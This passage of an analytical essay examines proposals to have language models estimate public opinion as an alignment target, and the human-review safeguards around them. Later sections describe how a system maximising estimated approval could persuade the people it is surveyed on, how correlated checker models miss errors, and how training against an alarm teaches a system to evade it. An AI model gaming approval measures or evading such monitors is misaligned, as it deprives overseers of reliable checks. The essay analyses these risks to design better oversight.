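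That requirement conflicts with one of the advantages Leike claims, which is that a simulation can include combinations of traits that no available participant has. Leike's example is an Asian transgender man who was born in Sweden in the 1950s and likes Greg Egan's novels. But the post also says that simulations can be checked against reality only when the backgrounds belong to real people who could deliberate themselves, so nobody can check the views of the simulated participants who add most to the panel's diversity.

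Leike lists many other weaknesses. Language models carry stereotypes from their training text, and they will probably always do worse on rare opinions and unfamiliar situations. Making simulated people change their minds as they learn is technically difficult. The few people whose deliberations the developer records have far more influence than everyone else, and most of the public takes no part, which weakens the system's legitimacy. No person is responsible when a decision turns out badly. The method of combining votes strongly affects the outcome, and a majority vote tends to neglect minorities who feel strongly. Leike also warns against relying too much on simulated democracy for important decisions.

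The post links the idea to coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Leike's system would instead represent the values people hold now. If those values changed, developers would have to record new deliberations, so moral progress would happen at human speed.

The failed simulations of the Shin-Kori panel support several of these worries, and Jang and colleagues argue against using simulated participants in place of the public in policy decisions. But the simulations didn't fully test Leike's proposal, because the team used ordinary models and skipped the third step. A model trained on thousands of hours of recorded deliberation might do better.

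### Six simulated citizens per question

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), mainly from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, worried more about what chatbots prefer than about what they say. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices formed fairly consistent rankings. Some of these rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers wanted to replace such preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen panel that studies and discusses an issue before deciding, so they simulated one.

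1. They paired up 373 outcomes to make 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes is better. The paper's examples of outcomes range from a national carbon tax to receiving a kayak.
2. For each question, they drew six people from the same census survey as Verasight's THESEUS poll, with their age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. They then made each person a Democrat or a Republican at random, with equal chances.
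3. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, voted as each of the six. If four chose outcome A, the target for that question was 4/6, or 67%.
4. They trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,196 of the questions, until its probability of choosing each outcome was close to the vote share.
5. On the other 2,550 questions, they checked how often the small model preferred the outcome that most of the six had chosen.

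The fourth step minimises −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B), where p is the share of votes for A, and P(A) and P(B) are the small model's probabilities of answering A and B. This expression is lowest when P(A) = p. A second term penalises changes in how the model processes ordinary text, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities.

Agreement in the last step rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, or from about 1,870 questions to about 2,310. This figure measures how well a small language model learned to copy a larger one playing six people. The paper reports no comparison with a human assembly or with human answers to the same questions.

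"Assembly" is also a loose description, because the six simulated citizens received no information and voted without talking to each other. Mazeika and colleagues chose assemblies as a model because learning and discussion are supposed to produce balanced decisions, but the simulation included neither. It is therefore a very small silicon sample, which at best estimates current opinion.

Six votes are also a noisy measure of the larger model's average answer. Suppose 60% of all possible simulated citizens prefer outcome A. A panel of six would have a majority for A only 54% of the time, a tie 28%, and a majority for B 18%. Training on thousands of questions averages out much of this noise, but it doesn't remove errors that the simulated citizens share.

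The test is also easier than "2,550 new questions" suggests. The researchers held back only questions, so each of the 373 outcomes still appeared about 55 times in training. A model that had learned one overall ranking of those outcomes could answer most of the test questions without predicting what people would think of an outcome it hadn't seen.

The lack of human data matters most for political bias. Party was assigned at random, so a Black woman in Mississippi was as likely to be a Republican as a white rancher in Wyoming. There were no independents. The prompt also included instructions for Democrats not to assume far-left views and for Republicans not to assume moderate ones. Both instructions push the votes to the right, presumably to offset the usual leftward lean of language models. Without human answers, nobody can tell whether this correction is too large or too small.

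Mazeika and colleagues report that the trained model was visibly less biased on a map of political positions. But a single model simulated both the citizens and the politicians used as reference points on that map. The result shows that training can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target, but it can't show that the target matches public opinion.

A model also doesn't always act on its stated preferences. When asked open-ended questions, the trained model named its top-ranked option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before training. So even if its new ranking had matched the public's perfectly, its open-ended answers would usually have differed from the public's top choice. The team describes the method as preliminary and hopes others will develop better simulations.

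### Developers who asked people

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) distinguishes projects that predict people's judgements from those that help people deliberate and those that apply principles people have supplied. It also mentions that Meta used deliberative polls of real people to devise rules on bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Other large developers have collected public input too, usually as principles or ratings.

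Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles that a model uses to judge answers. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried letting the public write one. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults for rules that a chatbot should follow. Participants suggested 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's suggestions. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant or offensive, which left 275 statements.

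To choose among the statements, the researchers used a score designed to protect minorities. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and a statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants. If 99% of that group and 60% of the other agree with a statement, it has 91% support overall but scores only 0.59. If 86% of each group agree with another statement, it scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would qualify, even though it has less support overall.

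*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises this kind of constitution for being easy to understand and debate, but objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right. Multiplying the shares protects the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority that the software doesn't put in its own group. If a religious community makes up 10% of each group and rejects a principle that everyone else accepts, the principle scores 0.81 and passes.

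The finished constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). Anthropic's brief *Collective Constitutional AI* estimates that the two shared about half their values. The model trained on the public version was as good at language and mathematics as the one trained on the company's version, and showed less social bias. However, Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely it followed the principles.

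The researchers also made decisions that participants might have disputed. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. AI agents that can send emails can now do so, but the constitution omits the public's view on whether they should.

Anthropic's staff led the writing of a later constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors and acknowledges feedback from colleagues and outside reviewers. Anthropic still surveys the public, but it doesn't describe the answers as a training target. In a poll of 51,993 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This low trust is a good reason for companies to seek outside input, but people who distrust them may not be reassured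 by input a company has simulated.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than write principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 sensitive prompts. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time.

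Where these rankings differed from people's, OpenAI looked for changes to the document in two ways. In one, a language model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise the indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't show the final versions to the participants, so it can't be sure that the changes match what they meant. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

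A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a tested prediction of public preferences. It turned the participants' reasons into scoring criteria for each prompt. People rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and an answer earns points for the criteria it meets. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person.

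The researchers then asked 982 people, including 297 who had not been in the first study, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking. Agreement with individuals was lower partly because people disagree with each other, so even a score that always picked the majority's favourite would often differ from individual choices.

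This test is much more informative than the one in *Utility Engineering*, because new human judgements could have shown that the scores were wrong. However, the new answers were all versions of one that people had already ranked first, so the test provides less evidence of how accurate the scores would be for very different answers.

Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a way to diagnose models and warn that a higher score isn't always better. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". One criterion in the shorter set rewarded answers that affirm same-sex relationships as morally equal to heterosexual ones. Many parents around the world would object to such an answer, while others would object if the chatbot left the affirmation out. Because the criterion is in plain words, critics can find it, remove it and check whether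 the ranking of models changes.

### Who would notice a mistake

If a model predicts that the wrong side is ahead, as the Korean personas did on three of eight policy questions, the procedure Mazeika and colleagues used would reward the trained model for repeating the mistake. The trained model would gain a point for the wrong answer and lose one for the public's real answer, so its test score would rise as it learned the error. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, the people whose views the system had misjudged would read the statement a few minutes later and rate it poorly.

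| | What real people supply | What a model predicts | Who could notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | Opinions, then ratings of the result | Each member's agreement | The members of the group |
| Leike | Recorded deliberations, occasional real panels | What a new panel would decide | The people imitated, real panels, users who object |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Census records | Every vote | Nobody, unless someone runs a human survey |
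| Huang and colleagues | Principles and votes on them | Which answers fit the principles | Outsiders who compare the published votes with the constitution |
| Hitzig and colleagues | Criteria, ratings and new rankings | Which answer people prefer | People who rank new answers, readers of the criteria |

As proposed, Leike's design has the most safeguards, but some are stronger than others. Only the panels of real people can show whether people would have reached the same decision, and cutting those panels would save a developer the most.

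Real public input makes mistakes about what people said easier to find, but a model can still misapply a principle that the public chose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a broader objection to research, funded by AI companies, that treats democracy as deliberation by randomly chosen panels. It argues that this is an incomplete model of how a healthy democracy works.

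A basic check on a simulated assembly would cost only about $2,250. At Verasight's price of about $4.50 an interview, that would cover 500 people answering 20 of the test questions each. The resulting 100 human answers on each of 100 questions would be enough to tell whether the simulated majority matches the real one wherever the public isn't closely divided. Like the six simulated votes, the survey would measure what people think before any deliberation.

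## What changes when a powerful system acts on the estimate

Only 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them, according to Morris and colleagues, so surveys keep getting harder and more expensive to run. Language models are much faster. This matters most for an AI system that makes thousands of decisions a day, because nobody could poll the public about each one. Without an estimate, the system or the officials in charge of it would have to guess what people want.

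### How well politicians guess

Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, in *Inaccurate Politicians*, tested how accurate such guesses are. They interviewed 866 elected politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. Outside Switzerland, 488 of them estimated what share of people with an opinion supported each of eight current proposals. They compared these estimates with surveys of the public, and asked ordinary citizens to make the same estimates.

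| | Politicians | Citizens | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (points) | 17.6 | 20.9 | 28.6–32.0 |
| Wrong side ahead, out of 8 proposals | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |

Most of the wrong-side errors were not close calls: 70% concerned proposals on which at least 60% of people took the same side. The politicians were about as inaccurate when estimating the views of their own party's voters.

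Random guessing is also a very weak baseline. If real support is p, a random guess between 0 and 1 is off by 0.25 + (p − 0.5)² on average. Random guesses were off by an average of 28.6 points in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, so always answering "50%" would have been off by at most 19 points on average there (√0.036). The same calculation gives a limit of 26 points in Germany. The politicians may not have done much better than that.

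No published study seems to have put the same questions to politicians and language models. Indirect comparisons favour the models on familiar American issues. On 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, the well-known models had average errors of 8 to 14 points and were wrong about the majority 10% to 20% of the time, compared with 29% for the politicians. *Inferring the Public Mind* reports error rates of 4% to 9% for GPT-4 on four Pew polls that were recent at the time. But the Korean personas were off by 31 points and wrong about the majority on three of eight questions, which is worse than the politicians on both measures. The politicians had to answer without looking anything up, and in Belgium they took about half a minute per proposal. An official with a recent poll would do much better than either.

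People also misjudge public opinion. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) uses a survey in 125 countries that asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income to fight climate change. Worldwide, 69% would, but people believed that only 43% of others would. An overseer who shared that belief would mistake a large majority for a minority.

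The study tested whether models can predict this mistaken belief. When given each country's real level of willingness, Claude 3.5 Haiku came within about 5 points on average, roughly as close as an ordinary regression. With only the country's name, it was off by 7.6 points. The result also suggests that developers could be misled, because a model that has learned what people believe about one another might report that belief when asked what people want, though the study didn't test this.

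### Searching for the highest score

If the model has no overall bias, a minister who asks about one policy gets an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. But a system that compares many policies and picks the one with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high.

Suppose every policy has 50% support, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 8 points. The highest estimate will then exceed 50% by an average of 8 points times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of policies.

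| Policies compared | Expected maximum | Average overestimate of the winner (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 31 |

After comparing 100 policies, the system would on average report 70% support for one that half the public opposes.

Real policies differ in popularity, which makes the search more worthwhile. If real support also varies with a standard deviation of 8 points, the policy with the highest estimate among 100 is on average 14 points more popular than a typical policy, which is half of its 28-point lead in the estimates.

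Verasight found that the model is much less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, and this gap makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 policies are equally popular, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points on the 90 familiar policies and 16 points on the 10 unfamiliar ones. The highest estimate will go to an unfamiliar policy about 95% of the time. A system that maximises the estimate will therefore keep choosing the kind of policy that the model estimates least accurately.

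There are several known ways to reduce this overestimate. In the example where real support and errors vary by the same amount, halving each estimate's distance from the average makes the winner's estimate correct on average. Developers can shrink estimates more where they expect larger errors, which Gong and colleagues could partly predict from the question and the group. They can also choose at random from the highest-scoring policies instead of always taking the top one. With 100 equally popular policies, choosing from the top 20 reduces the average overestimate from 20 points to about 11.

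The most reliable remedy is to poll people about the winning policy. Their answers played no part in the selection, so 400 interviews give the usual margin of error of about 5 points. But the system must not keep submitting proposals until one passes. Suppose a proposal needs 54% support in a poll of 400 to pass, and real support for every proposal is 50%. Each proposal has about a 5% chance of passing, but if the system can submit 20, at least one will pass about two times in three.

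### Raising approval by changing minds

A system that has to achieve high approval can find policies that people like, or it can persuade people to like the policies it has chosen. When a model estimates that approval, persuading real people raises the score only if developers keep updating the model with new surveys. The surveys that would expose overestimates therefore also give the system a reason to influence the people who answer them.

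In experiments, language models are now very good at persuading people to support policies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model or a person trying to win them over, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had done about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

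The advantage extended to behaviour. When people could give away some of a £1 bonus, a conversation with a model raised the average donation to a children's charity by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The models seem to have won simply by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when limited to human speed and message length, they did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. Maximising approval would thus do little to keep a system truthful unless somebody checked what it told people.

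But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a median of 10 months, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use. Some of its 3,160 participants got a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

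*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. That is reassuring about chatbots and election campaigns, which have to compete for attention, but less so about a system that also runs a public service, since people who need a school place or a benefit payment can't easily avoid talking to it. If such a system raised support for a policy by even 1 percentage point, it would turn 49.5% support into a majority.

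One good defence is for developers to measure approval months after the system last spoke to people, when most of a conversation's effect will have faded. Another is to survey a random group that the system is not allowed to contact, and treat any gap between that group and everyone else as a warning. Disclosure may also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that, in a test on 60 British policy issues, telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues report that merely labelling a message as AI-generated has not had that effect.

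Banning all influence on opinion would go too far, since explaining a policy can change minds for good reasons. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but asking people whether a chatbot deceived them is a poor way to enforce it, because they rarely noticed inaccurate claims.

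An estimate can also influence opinion without any attempt to persuade. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she worries about leaders asking AI what the public thinks and then reflecting the answer back to the public. If a minister announces that 60% of people support a plan, some people may start to support it because they think others do. A later poll would seem to confirm an estimate that was wrong when the minister announced it.

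### Two models with the same blind spot

One safeguard is to have a second model check the first. Suppose each model wrongly passes 10% of the actions that most people would oppose. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those actions get past both. If the second model makes the same mistakes as the first, 10% still get through, and the check makes people more confident without catching any more errors.

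Searching for high scores makes this worse. In the example with 100 equally popular policies, the first model overestimates support for the top-scoring policy by 20 points on average. A second model with independent errors would have an average error of zero on that policy, so comparing the two estimates would usually reveal the problem. If the two models' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.7, the second model will also overestimate support, by 14 points on average (0.7 × 20). With real support at 45%, the first model's estimate would typically be 65% and the second's 59%.

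Nobody seems to have tested using one company's model to check another's estimates of public opinion, but different models often err in the same direction. All nine model configurations that Parikh and colleagues tested overestimated support for Kamala Harris. If the models were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, that would happen only once in 512 tries. In the Shin-Kori simulations, models from several companies produced a majority against finishing the reactors. Using a different company's model as the checker is better than using the same one twice, but probably by less than most people would assume.

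A check is more useful when it comes from a different kind of evidence, such as a regression trained on human answers or, better, a small human survey. Even officials' poor guesses could help. Most of the politicians in the four-country study thought the public was more conservative than it was, while *Inferring the Public Mind* found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaned towards Democratic views. These errors run in opposite directions, so an official and a model are unlikely to make the same mistake, and a disagreement between them would be a good reason to pay for a poll.

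### Predicting agreement and getting it

Someone who knows you well may be able to predict that you would lend them your car, but they still have to ask before taking it. Lazar and Manuali (2024) make a related point about politics in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They consider proposals for AI agents that predict how each citizen would vote and then vote in the citizen's place. They think that current models can't do this reliably, but they object to the proposals even on the assumption that the agents work well.

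1. People with opposed interests and values have to live under the same decisions, so those who lose need a reason to accept the result.
2. A fair vote gives them one. Everyone can see how the votes produced the outcome, and each citizen had an equal say.
3. A language model doesn't, because nobody can inspect how it got from people's views to the outcome, or prove that no one tampered with it.
4. People also change their minds by arguing with opponents, and taking part in politics is valuable in itself. Agents that extrapolate from a survey remove the need for both.

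Lazar and Manuali add that politics brings out information and new ideas that a survey of existing preferences would miss. They would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions and use them instead to help citizens find and discuss information.

The third step is the easiest to answer. Lazar and Manuali object that running the model again could give a different result. If a government published the model, the prompts and the random numbers used, anyone with enough computing power could reproduce the result exactly. But a citizen on the losing side would then know only that the model had produced 52% support, not why.

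Ministers and regulators make most decisions without a vote, often with a mistaken idea of what people want, and Lazar and Manuali concede that politicians often represent voters badly. Voters accept this because they chose the government and can remove it. If a minister may legitimately rely on advisers and polls, it is hard to see why relying on a good estimate from a language model would be wrong, as long as the minister remains answerable for the decision. By the same reasoning, voters could authorise an AI system to make a limited set of decisions and keep the power to dismiss it.

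Citizens could also give permission individually. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) develops agents that each represent one person, and tests them on Brazilians' choices between proposals from the 2022 presidential candidates. For left-wing participants, the models predicted with at least 80% accuracy which proposals from the left-wing candidate, Lula, they chose over those of his rival, Jair Bolsonaro. A rule based only on political orientation was 71% accurate. The models still make mistakes, but a person who can read what their agent is going to do, correct it and switch it off has given something much closer to consent than a person whose views a government has only predicted.

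These answers depend on people really being able to correct and dismiss the system. If it acts before anyone hears about it, or if nobody can switch it off without losing a service they need, citizens haven't authorised very much. The answers also do little about the fourth step, because no agent can do its owner's arguing for them. Lazar and Manuali accept that this matters far more for the coercive power of the state than for how a chatbot talks to people.

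### Raising an alarm or setting the goal

Overseers can use the estimate as an alarm, or the system can use it as a goal. As an alarm, it can be useful even when it is fairly inaccurate. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, and most people would oppose 50 of them. The estimate flags 80% of those 50 and mistakenly flags 10% of the other 950. Human reviewers then have 135 actions to review, including 40 that most people would oppose. If they had picked 135 actions at random, they would have found about seven.

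The alarm still misses ten unpopular actions. If the alarm has no influence on what the system proposes, those few misses happen by chance. But if developers train the system to avoid flags, it will learn to propose more actions like those ten, because avoiding the alarm will in effect have become a goal. Developers who want the alarm to keep working should therefore not use its results in training.

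| | An estimate that triggers human review | An estimate that the system maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Has to score unwelcome actions lower than welcome ones most of the time, overall and within groups | Has to be right about the size of support, especially for the highest-scoring actions, in every affected group and after the action takes effect |
| Fresh human data | Regular surveys about a random sample of actions, including ones that raised no alarm | A new survey before each important action, with people the system has not tried to influence |
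| Appeal | Anyone affected can ask for a review of an action that raised no alarm | Anyone affected can have the action suspended until a person with the power to cancel it has decided |

A constant bias does little harm to an alarm, because overseers can move the threshold. If every estimate is 10 points too high, they can flag everything below 60% instead of 50%. Errors that differ between groups are harder to correct. Overseers who want to protect small groups need an alarm that goes off when any group is likely to object strongly. Errors of 20 or 30 points are common for groups, so many of those alarms will be false. False alarms waste reviewers' time, whereas a system that maximises the estimate would act on the same errors.

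An alarm is also cheaper to check. If overseers survey people about 100 randomly chosen actions that raised no alarm and find none that people oppose, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such actions are unpopular. At Verasight's prices, asking 100 people about each action would cost around $2,250, the same as the check on a simulated assembly. Overseers have to keep surveying for as long as the system runs, because the public and the system's proposals will change.

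Checking the estimate on a random sample of actions is not enough for a system that maximises it, because searching for high scores tends to select actions whose scores are too high. Polling 400 people about one action costs about $90 if each person answers 20 such questions. That is trivial for a new tax, but polling on every action of a system that takes 1,000 a day would cost $90,000 a day, and the system would have to wait for the answers. Developers could realistically poll people only about important actions, so they would also need a reliable way to identify them.

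Appeals matter most where an action is hard to undo. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, who has drawn up rules for political parties that use simulated focus groups, told Karpas that using the groups for internal brainstorming carries little risk. But he argues that they are too risky a basis for deciding whether to enter an alliance. Under the same rule, an AI system could try out a new bus timetable based on a prediction, since passengers can complain and get the old one back, but it could not demolish the bus station.

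Using the estimate as an alarm also leaves room for policies that people come to like later. Stockholm's congestion charge had 34% support in 2005, the year before its trial, and 68% six years later. A system that maximised estimated support would have dropped the charge in 2005, even if its estimate was accurate. If the low estimate had instead triggered a human review, the reviewers could still have gone ahead with a trial and a referendum.
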